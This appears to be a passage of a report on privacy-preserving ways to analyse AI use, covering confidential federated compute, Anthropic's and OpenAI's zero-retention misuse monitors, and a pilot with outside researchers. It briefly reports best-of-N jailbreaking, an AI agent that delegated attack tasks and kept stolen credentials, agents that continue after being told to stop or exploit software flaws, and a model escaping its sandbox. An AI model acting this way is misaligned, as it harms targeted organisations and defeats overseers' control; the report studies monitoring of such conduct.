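Sealed hardware can leak information through side channels, which are clues in its behaviour such as the timing and length of its encrypted messages. Cheu and colleagues acknowledged that their system did not yet protect against these. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all Google employees, then found in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) that an insider could use side channels in Google's platform to get around differential privacy. They have built one defence and proposed another, but other side channels remain unsolved.

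Chip makers are unlikely to close all these gaps. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SNPeek* that Intel, AMD and Arm exclude some of these leaks from their hardware's security guarantees, which leaves application developers to deal with them.

The system also depends on the chip maker being independent of Google. If the two colluded, a chip could falsely certify which program it was running.

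Outsiders also cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The key service erases each key after a set period, which makes the upload unreadable, but it gets the time from Google's machines. Google has some incentive to keep the clock right, because phones reject keys that have expired or are not yet valid.

Even with these gaps, misuse is much harder than on an ordinary server, where an employee with the right password could read the transcripts. Google calls these results "provably private", but a leak is still possible.

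### Zero-trust aggregation and Android's safety classifiers

In May 2026, Google announced a design that protects individual data even if the sealed hardware fails. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how the design combines the hardware with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of many people's numbers but not each person's number.

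In a simplified example, three phones want to report 1, 0 and 1 safety warnings. Each adds a secret number (37, 52 and 11 respectively) and sends Google the result. Google receives 38, 52 and 12, which add up to 102. A small committee of phones helps Google recover only the sum of the secret numbers, 100. Google subtracts this from 102 to get the correct total of 2, without learning which phones had a warning. The real protocol uses stronger encryption, splits the key for decrypting the total among the committee's members, and adds noise for differential privacy.

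Older versions required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) proposed protocols in which each phone sends a single message and doesn't have to wait for the others. The new design also needs only one message per phone. Sealed hardware still proves that Google is running the published protocol, but no individual's data appears unencrypted on a server, even inside the sealed area.

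This method supports far fewer kinds of analysis. A model in the data centre can't read an encrypted transcript, so each phone has to turn its data into numbers before sending anything.

The new design suits SafetyCore, an Android service that already classifies content on the phone and powers the sensitive content warnings in Google's messaging app. Google promises in *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* that the phone doesn't share the classifications with the company. Under the new design, phones would send encrypted data about how well the classifier works, and Google would see only totals.

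Gascón and Raykova name only one error rate, the true-positive rate, which is the share of unwanted content that the classifier catches. If people received 1,000 unwanted images and the classifier flagged 900, the rate would be 90%. Gascón and Raykova don't explain how phones would count the other 100, and they report no measured rates. Phones could count warnings, and perhaps how often people dismissed them, which would give a rough idea of the false alarms. But phones can't count a missed image unless the user or some other check identifies it.

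The radiology model has the same problem. Secure aggregation could add up the radiologists' corrections across many hospitals, but not the omissions that no radiologist noticed.

### How Meta's and Apple's systems differ

Meta keeps the program inside its sealed hardware as simple as possible so that outsiders can inspect it more easily. In Papaya, the phone does most of the analysis by running a short database query that an analyst wrote. The sealed program only adds up the answers, applies noise and withholds results for small groups. A phone can refuse a query whose privacy settings are too weak.

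Srinivas and colleagues tested Papaya on nearly 100 million Android phones, using measurements such as how long network requests took. Papaya had collected about 85% of the data after 16 hours and more than 96% after four days. The researchers kept a central copy of the data for comparison. With ε at 1, adding noise to the totals made almost no visible difference to the distribution of request times. Adding noise on each phone produced errors of about 2 percentage points, which would often be acceptable.

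Papaya tracks the privacy loss of each query but not the total across queries, which grows as a phone answers more of them. Meta tries to keep analysts from querying the same data repeatedly, but it had no strict overall limit when the paper appeared.

Apple relies on local noise for Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a written request. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular phrase, and each device sometimes gives a random answer instead of the true one. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it. Apple found this useful for choosing what to test. For example, it can use requests that combine several things, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", to check whether a new model can draw them together.

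Emails are too long and varied for this, so Apple uses synthetic examples instead. A language model writes a large set of invented messages, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple converts each one into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails, then sends back a noisy report of which invented message is closest. Apple learns which messages are selected most often. It can then create variants of those messages, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

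In April 2025 Apple planned to extend its use of differential privacy to several writing and image features, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple's September 2026 policy still allows it to collect trends this way only from people who have agreed to share analytics.

The synthetic method gives engineers text that they can run through a new model, which a topic count does not. But devices match this text to the emails people receive, not to mistakes in the summaries that Apple's model writes, so Apple gets realistic test cases but still has to find the failures itself. An unusual email is also matched to the closest synthetic message, even if the two are very different, so Apple won't learn about kinds of messages that its model didn't generate.

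### From counting to training

In September 2026, Google described a system that improves a model directly from people's private data, without anyone first identifying the model's problems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes using the system to train language models for Gboard.

In Google's older method, federated learning, each phone calculated small adjustments to the model and sent only those. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, and sealed machines do all the training. The access policy contains the complete training program, so outsiders can read that program in the public log.

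The change let many more phones take part. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days, because many never received a task or couldn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with it as with the existing model and changed its suggestions about as often. The new model's privacy loss was a third as large on the researchers' scale. By a standard conversion, ε fell from about 6.6 to 3.7 when δ is one in a million.

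These models have at most 10 million parameters, 400 times fewer than Gemma 3 4B. Keyboard data is also unusually easy to learn from, because the next word someone types is the right answer. A hospital's records would contain the right answer only where a radiologist had corrected the draft, and differential privacy would limit how much the model could learn from a few such corrections.

The new system also depends more on the hardware than the old one, because the training data now leaves the phone. Zero-trust aggregation reduces that dependence, but it can only add numbers. Developers currently have to choose between richer analysis and protection that still holds if the hardware fails.

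### What business customers could reuse

Published code and attestation would work as well for a hospital as for a phone. Before sending any data, the hospital could require the developer's machine to prove that it is running an agreed program, and the hospital's security staff could compile the published code to check the hash. The hospital should also require the policy to include the exact questions. Daly and colleagues' design comes close to this because the whole program is public, but the operator can still load extra instructions while the program runs, so the hospital would have to forbid that.

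Customers could also safely combine small counts on a sealed machine. For example, ten hospitals might each have three radiologists affected by the same unlisted failure. A model on the same machine could match different descriptions of the same fault, such as "omits second lesion" and "misses additional tumour".

The hospitals would need to choose the machine's location carefully. Zhang and colleagues don't consider attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the hardware, so a neutral data centre would be safer than the developer's.

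Business customers have far fewer users than large phone deployments, so rare failures are harder to detect. If a failure affects one user in 100,000, about 180 of 17.8 million phone users would encounter it, easily enough for it to appear in a differentially private report. Across 40 business customers with 5,000 users each, only two of the 200,000 users would encounter it, which is too few. Common problems would still be clear in the pooled total.

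Google's system also needs a live connection. A phone has to fetch a key, check the public log and upload its data before the key expires. Devices in an air-gapped hospital can't do any of this. Staff could carry encrypted files out by hand, but those files would contain patients' conversations, which the air gap is meant to keep inside.

Apple's synthetic data method would be easier to adapt. A developer could include a few thousand invented requests with each software update, and the hospital could send back noisy totals showing which ones best matched its real requests. No conversation would leave the hospital. Because the hospital could add the noise centrally, it would need far fewer users than Apple does.

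Customers with zero data retention most resemble Google's phone users, because their conversations already pass through the developer's machines over a live connection. A sealed program could classify each conversation as it arrived and keep only a running total. Google's version stores encrypted uploads until it processes them in a batch. A zero-retention contract might not allow that storage, even though nobody can read the uploads.

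## Safety monitoring when business customers keep their own records

In 2026, AI companies and their business customers argued publicly over who may store a zero-retention customer's conversations. For safety, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to detect misuse that unfolds over many conversations, which software can't do if it deletes each conversation as soon as it has answered. Both companies eventually designed systems in which the customer keeps the conversations and automated monitors scan them. These monitors process business conversations that the developer's staff can't read, but they look for little other than abuse.

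### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of prompts and responses for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to switch storage on to use the new models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already stored, or for businesses using other models.

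Anthropic held the records of customers who bought from it directly, while AWS and Google held those of customers who used Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read a stored conversation. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and they could not alter the log that recorded each access.

Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^500).

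A developer could catch that trick without storing any text, by counting the requests its safeguards refused from each account. Other attacks may involve no refusals. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described one in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers ask such questions every day, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

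Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, so the monitor has to compare them with the account's normal activity. In September, Anthropic reported an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites this operation as an example of what checking requests individually can miss.

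Anthropic also saw value in having a person review flagged conversations to confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. The company seems to have been sincere about the danger, since it made the rule despite the risk to its business. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow.

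### Why regulated customers objected

The rule was unpopular. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to Willing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

Anthropic says most of the businesses it consulted understood the security argument, but many still found the rule difficult to accept. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about storage and auditing. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They already had staff trained and cleared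 to review such material, whereas Anthropic's reviewers were outsiders.

Stored conversations are a risk even if nobody at the developer reads them, because a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. A law firm that had promised its clients the same protection could not keep that promise under Anthropic's rule.

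The GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis and suitable safeguards, so Willing goes too far in describing storage of this kind as a violation. The phrase "awkward to sign off", from The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, is more accurate.

### OpenAI's plan to leave the content with the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI announced it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking each interaction separately misses some serious risks, but disagreed about whether the developer has to hold the text.

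In Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention customer's prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys.

When the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers investigate using their own records and can send OpenAI some of the content if they want to appeal. OpenAI's staff see content only if the customer shares it, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those images and has people review them because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

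In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the developer to keep the alert. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. "Zero data retention" therefore describes only what the developer keeps. A customer that previously let its conversations disappear would now have to store them and protect them from theft and court demands.

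OpenAI's approach gives the developer little information for resolving a disputed case. A category such as "cyberattack", rated high severity, could apply to a criminal or to a security firm testing a client's network with permission. If OpenAI suspends the security firm, the firm may have to reveal its client's secrets to get its account back.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that Anthropic was preparing a similar system, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. More than 100 customers had helped design it, including eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

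Customers can keep their conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer. Storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants all the protections has to choose all three. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

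Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. So for almost three months, Anthropic went without monitoring that it had called essential in August. It may have judged that these customers posed little danger for a short time, and it could still check single requests. But the decision suggests that commercial pressure also mattered. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

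Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. When the monitor detects a threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can fetch this from its own cloud storage or load it into the software it uses to track other security alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The team looks up the flagged transcripts in its own records and reports back to Anthropic.

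The beta covers customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through AWS and Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is planned. On Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves that company's environment. AWS's standard terms for the most capable Claude models let AWS staff review stored conversations, and the beta gives eligible Bedrock customers an alternative to those terms.

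| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 9 June, with exceptions since September | Previewed 19 August, in tests with early customers | Public beta since 23 November |
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in a version under development | The customer, in its own cloud account |
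| Who controls the keys | The company storing the content, unless an eligible customer manages its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What reads the content | Automated safety systems | Automated safety systems | Automated safety systems, which the cloud company runs on Bedrock and Google's service |
| What the customer receives | No routine alert described | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
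| What the developer receives | Flagged conversations, if it stores them | The alert's category and severity | The customer's report on the case |
| Who may read flagged content | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

### What the companies have not explained

Software has to decrypt a conversation before scanning it, whoever owns the storage, so encryption keys can give a misleading impression of secrecy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. If Anthropic's program can read a bank's conversations, the bank has to trust that the program does only what Anthropic has described.

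Google's phones address this problem by verifying which code will read their data before they upload it to a trusted execution environment. Neither company's announcement describes a similar check for customers. OpenAI has at least considered one. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its private infrastructure team, discussed sealed hardware and remote attestation as a basis for safety checks in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the USENIX security conference. Tetali listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because customers would need to approve each new version of a monitor, while a developer that has just discovered a new attack will want to change the monitor within hours.

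OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it has done either. Anthropic published a paper on the privacy design of its June rule, but its announcement of the newer system gives few technical details. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria its software uses to classify something as an attack.

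Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic does not give the length of the rolling window or explain why the June rule specified 30 days. The length limits what the monitor can detect. If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, a 30-day window will never contain two of them. A longer window would catch attackers who wait longer between steps, but it would leave more stored conversations for someone to steal.

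### Who deals with the alerts

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff have to investigate the alerts. Neither company has published a false-alarm rate, but even a low one could create regular work. Suppose a bank's 5,000 employees each send 20 requests per working day, or 100,000 in total. If one request in 100,000 leads to a false alarm, the bank would have about one to investigate every working day. AI agents, which can make hundreds of requests for a single task, would add to that.

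But the bank's reviewers know things that the developer's reviewers don't. They can find out in minutes whether an employee who asked about breaking into a database had permission to test it. They can also tell someone using a stolen password from a colleague working late.

The weakness is that the customer may itself be responsible for the misuse. A company whose own managers are using Claude for fraud would receive the Safety Case about it, and would have little reason to send Anthropic an honest report. OpenAI's design is better here because OpenAI receives the category and severity whatever the customer does. Anthropic can reduce the danger by choosing its customers carefully. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, its application form, says that Anthropic has to confirm each organisation's eligibility and doesn't guarantee access. But this check is less useful against a dishonest employee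 in a respectable company, particularly if that employee works in the team that receives the alerts.

### Why a misuse alert says little about ordinary failures

These systems scan every conversation in the window, but they look for abuse and don't measure how well the model works, which the developer also needs to learn. If a hospital used Claude through one of them and Claude drafted a radiology conclusion that omitted a tumour, the system would not raise an alert.

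Anthropic would also not learn about new uses from Safety Cases, for example if half the hospital's doctors began to write discharge letters with Claude. It would not learn that an update had made the letters worse either, because the number of alerts could stay the same while the number of mistakes doubled.

The systems do look for one kind of model failure. Both companies want to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing after someone has told them to stop or by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. In these cases the user may have done nothing wrong, so an alert would indicate a fault in the developer's own product.

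If OpenAI collects the categories and severities from all its customers, it could count these alerts before and after each release. A rise from 40 to 90 alerts per million sessions, for example, would be a valuable warning, unless OpenAI had also changed the detector or gained customers who give their agents riskier work. OpenAI has not announced such a count. Anthropic could produce one only if its customers reliably sent reports with consistent categories.

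A developer needs more than a count of incidents to fix the fault that caused them. When OpenAI's internal model escaped a sandbox, the company needed detailed records to build new tests. If a customer's agent had done the same under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have seen only the incident's category and severity. To build the tests, it would have had to ask the customer for the instructions, the agent's actions and a description of the environment. The customer might agree, since it presumably wants its agents to stop escaping, but a bank, for example, would first have to remove anything confidential.

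Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the conversations to train its models or classifiers, so if the monitor misses an attack, Anthropic cannot use the stored conversations to train a better one. Customers' reports could show which kinds of alert are usually false, but they won't reveal attacks that both the monitor and the customer missed.

### Could the same records support aggregate analysis?

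A customer that stores 30 days of conversations for safety monitoring already has most of what a system like Clio needs: the storage, the encryption keys and a way for automated software to read the text. A second program could read the same records, check whether users had corrected a factual mistake, and send the developer only a total.

The second program would need minimum group sizes and noise, which a misuse monitor cannot use because a Safety Case is useful only if it helps the security team find a particular account or session.

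Usage analysis would also need permission separate from that for safety monitoring. A customer that lets a monitor look for stolen passwords has not agreed to product research, and staff who accept a search for intruders may object to analysis of how often they correct the model's work.

Anthropic has another reason to keep safety monitoring separate from usage analysis. Some customers may have suspected that it introduced the June rule to get their data, though the company has insisted that it did not store conversations in order to train on them. Using its safety monitor to study what banks do with Claude would confirm that suspicion. Customers might then refuse the monitoring as well, leaving Anthropic worse off than before.

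Customers may also accept usage reports less readily than they accepted safety monitoring. The monitor benefits businesses because a stolen password endangers them at least as much as it endangers Anthropic. They also need the monitor to use the most capable models on terms their regulators will accept. A total of corrected mistakes benefits them less directly, by helping to improve a later model that their competitors can also buy. Anthropic could make such totals a condition of access, but its customers persuaded it to soften the June rule in less than three months.

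### Customers outside these systems

Both systems are for business customers in the cloud. OpenAI's covers eligible business and API customers and does not change the data settings of its consumer plans. Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise contract who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS. A small medical practice might therefore be unable to get the protections that Anthropic designed with the largest banks.

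An air-gapped hospital's network can't connect to a monitor run by Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company. The hospital could run a monitor inside its network, but someone would have to physically bring in updates about new attacks and take out any reports. AWS's plan to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in customers' own data centres may eventually lead to a monitor of this kind. So far, Anthropic's list of supported platforms includes only cloud services and its own products.

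A developer can't enforce a monitoring requirement on anyone who downloads its open weights. The hospital in Bonn could monitor its copy of DeepSeek-R1, but it would itself have to choose the software, investigate the alerts and decide whether to tell DeepSeek about them.

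## A trial in which outside researchers saw only totals

If customers analysed their own records and sent back only totals, the developer would have to interpret those totals without reading any conversations. Three groups of outside researchers worked under that restriction in 2026, in a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran on its own users' conversations. Anthropic held the conversations, ran the analysis and checked the results before handing them over, as a hospital would. The researchers were in the developer's position and could only write the questions and read the answers.

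Guo's article on company reports about AI use, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The pilot partly addresses that complaint because outsiders chose the questions, but the data and the tool were still Anthropic's.

### How the pilot worked

Anthropic began in February with three groups it already knew: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves, and could revise them one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version.

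Anthropic then ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on the Claude.ai website. METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from users who had agreed to let the company improve its models with their data. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model so the team could compare the two. The pilot excluded business customers, so its findings are about individual subscribers and free users.

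Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing it. They shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld or edited those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

| Team | Product studied | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations in them | Results by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% | Full paper |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33%, plus all the answers to one question | 3.85%, not counting that question | Early findings |
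| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% | Early findings |

The contracts let Anthropic object to a write-up only to protect privacy, prevent misuse, keep its own secrets or correct inaccuracies. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its tool, but the teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The clusters that the Imperial College team audited came from this pilot, and Anthropic has published them.

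### What Stanford found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied how much is at stake in the work people give Claude. A model rated each task by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. It rated 44% of tasks as consequential, such as a delicate email to a client, and another 12% as high-stakes, such as a contract or a regulatory filing. In legal and financial conversations, about 24% of tasks were high-stakes.

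In August, Anthropic summarised this result as "over half of Claude conversations", which is too high. The model found no task to rate in 34% of conversations, so the 56% applies only to the other 66%, and the share of all conversations is about 37%. The paper's abstract similarly gives the share of conversations in which Claude taught the user something as 67%, but that is a share of the 175,000 in which the user seemed to be trying to learn. The share of all conversations is 47%. Readers could catch both slips because Shao and colleagues published the counts, but a developer who received only the headline percentage from a customer could not catch a similar one.

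The model put 72% of conversations in a category called "human leads, AI assists", which suggests that people also kept control of the work. However, the category's definition was that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which is true of almost any chat in which someone has to supply a document or explain what they want. The figure may therefore reflect how chatbots work as much as how people choose to use them.

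The most useful results for a developer concern friction, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal. About half of the conversations contained friction. The model attributed it to Claude alone in 38.6% of those cases, to the user alone in 19.4%, and to both in the remaining 42%, typically because Claude misread a vague request. Users who corrected a factual error by Claude got something useful from the exchange 77% of the time, while those who reworded a request after an image was removed made no progress in 40% of cases.

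Anthropic's engineers could use that last figure to decide which part of the product to examine, but they could not learn from it who removed the images or why. Shao and colleagues could not open a conversation to find out. They also could not see when users gave up and started again in a new chat, so the total probably misses some of the worst failures.

### Early results from METR and Oxford

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. For each task, Claude guesses how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR compares the guess with the time the user spent. According to Anthropic, the preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

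METR (2026) had already tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven members of its own staff. It used a different model, GPT-5, whose estimates implied that staff finished these tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. But METR could ask its staff for their own estimates, and in most of the 34 cases it checked, the model's estimate was longer than theirs. The transcripts helped explain why. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it judged each session separately, so it missed work that somebody undid in a later one.

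In the pilot, METR could not read the sessions or question the users, so it compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which suggests that Claude can tell which tasks take longer, but it could still consistently overestimate how long they take. If Claude always doubled the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every estimate of time saved would be twice what it should be.

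A consistent overestimate matters less when comparing models. Suppose people work three times as fast with an old model and four times as fast with a new one. If Claude's estimates are double the true figures, they are six and eight, and the new model still comes out a third faster. Totals can therefore be better evidence of how the speedup changes between models than of how large it is, provided the error stays the same. The error might change if people give the newer model longer tasks and Claude overestimates the speedup on those by more.

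METR had far more access for a separate project on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic reports that in the team's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The team also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a study of ordinary web browsing.

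These links are hard to interpret. Claude may annoy people by refusing, or it may refuse people who were hostile from the start. If Claude judged both sides of each conversation, a cheerful transcript could also have raised its ratings of both the user's mood and its own warmth. Someone with access to a few hundred of the conversations could check for both problems.

### Questions that misfired

The pilot's main technical difficulty was that results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. The Stanford team saw this in rehearsals, when Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team sharpened the definitions until they matched every time.

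Perfect agreement is weaker evidence here because the team tested the final wording on the same conversations it had used to improve it. Even if the team had tested ten new conversations and found no mistakes, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%.

The team's next check used 10,000 WildChat conversations, too many to label by hand. It measured how evenly the answers were spread over the available categories:

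H_norm = −(Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ) / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread perfectly evenly. The question about stakes scored 0.75. This check can expose a question that gets the same answer almost every time, but it can't show that the answers are right. A program that picked categories at random would score close to 1.

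Answer options can still overlap, as they did in a question about politeness. The model chose from five options and classed 81.5% of users as "blunt". By the formula above, that set of answers scores only about 0.4. "Blunt" meant bare requests with no softening language, and "neutral" meant a matter-of-fact tone without the usual politeness markers, so a user who types "Summarise this report" fits both. There was also no option for conversations with too little evidence to judge. A small change to either definition might move much of that 81.5% into "neutral" even if users behaved the same way.

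Testing questions on public data first helped less than the teams had hoped. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's real traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real conversations. Its own researchers handle this by revising a question many times over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't do that because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

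Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because staff "strongly suspected" that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. They couldn't confirm this because nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations in this kind of research either. Anthropic has not said what the question was.

The pilot was also slow, and Anthropic says it took a lot of resources, mainly because of the steps taken to protect users' privacy and the researchers' independence. The partnerships started in February, the conversations date from April and May, and Stanford's paper came out in November. At the start of December, Anthropic still listed the other two papers as unfinished. That pace is acceptable for social science, but a developer checking whether last week's update made a model worse would need an answer within days.

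### How to read a cluster

Anthropic wrote guidance for the three teams on interpreting their results, and later published it. Anthropic first warns about questions that force an answer. It explains that if researchers ask Claude about users' attitude to running, Claude will find one even in a chat about books, perhaps by inferring that someone who wants to read prefers to sit still. If they ask for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one for each, however trivial.

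Suppose a developer asks a hospital's system, "What did the assistant get wrong?" about 1,000 drafted radiology conclusions, of which 20 contain a real error. If the model can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all 1,000. The hospital might report 400 conclusions as overconfident, 350 as too long and 250 as incomplete. The product would appear to the developer to fail every time, and the 20 real errors would be spread across the three categories.

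Anthropic recommends offering a "nothing notable" option or filtering the conversations first. This helps a great deal, but rare problems still look more common than they are. Suppose the model now catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 sound conclusions, or about 29. The hospital would then report about 47 errors, more than twice the true number, and most would be false alarms. Stanford's friction figure could be inflated in the same way. The model could answer that a conversation contained no friction, but the question counted any "difficulty, or misalignment", and a model asked to look for difficulty may well find some in a normal exchange.

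Cluster labels also tend to make conversations look worse than they are. Anthropic prompts Claude to prefer labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which is sensible for catching abuse, but Claude is inclined to name a problem even without that instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a correct answer, stated without hedging, that ends up in a cluster about "overconfidence". Labels also tend to reflect a cluster's most worrying conversations more than its typical ones.

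Cluster size is an unreliable measure of how common something is. Clio's clusters differ from run to run, even on the same conversations. A hospital's report might show a cluster called "omits secondary findings" with 120 conversations in June and 70 in July. The model may have improved, or 50 similar conversations may now be in a new cluster called "incomplete conclusions". Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

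For these reasons, Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains. It strongly recommends against treating clusters as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs.

### Sending questions to a customer's site

A developer who sent questions to a hospital would see as little of the underlying data as the pilot's researchers did, and would have fewer chances to revise the questions. The hospital would have to approve each new wording and review the results again. If it used differential privacy, every extra run would also use up some of the privacy budget. WildChat would be even less useful for testing questions about German radiology reports than it was for testing questions about Claude's ordinary traffic.

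The developer would also lose a safeguard that worked in the pilot. Anthropic's staff knew the tool well enough to notice that the answers to Oxford's question looked wrong. A hospital's reviewer would be checking for patients' details, and might approve a misleading description because it put nobody's privacy at risk.

Correcting the totals from a distance is risky. In the example of the 1,000 conclusions, a developer who knew that the model catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound conclusions could estimate the true error rate as

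(share flagged − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03).

With 47 conclusions flagged, the formula gives about 20 errors, which is right. But suppose the developer measured the 3% rate on public chats, and the rate on the hospital's reports is 5%. The model then flags 67 conclusions, and the formula gives about 43 errors, more than twice the true number.

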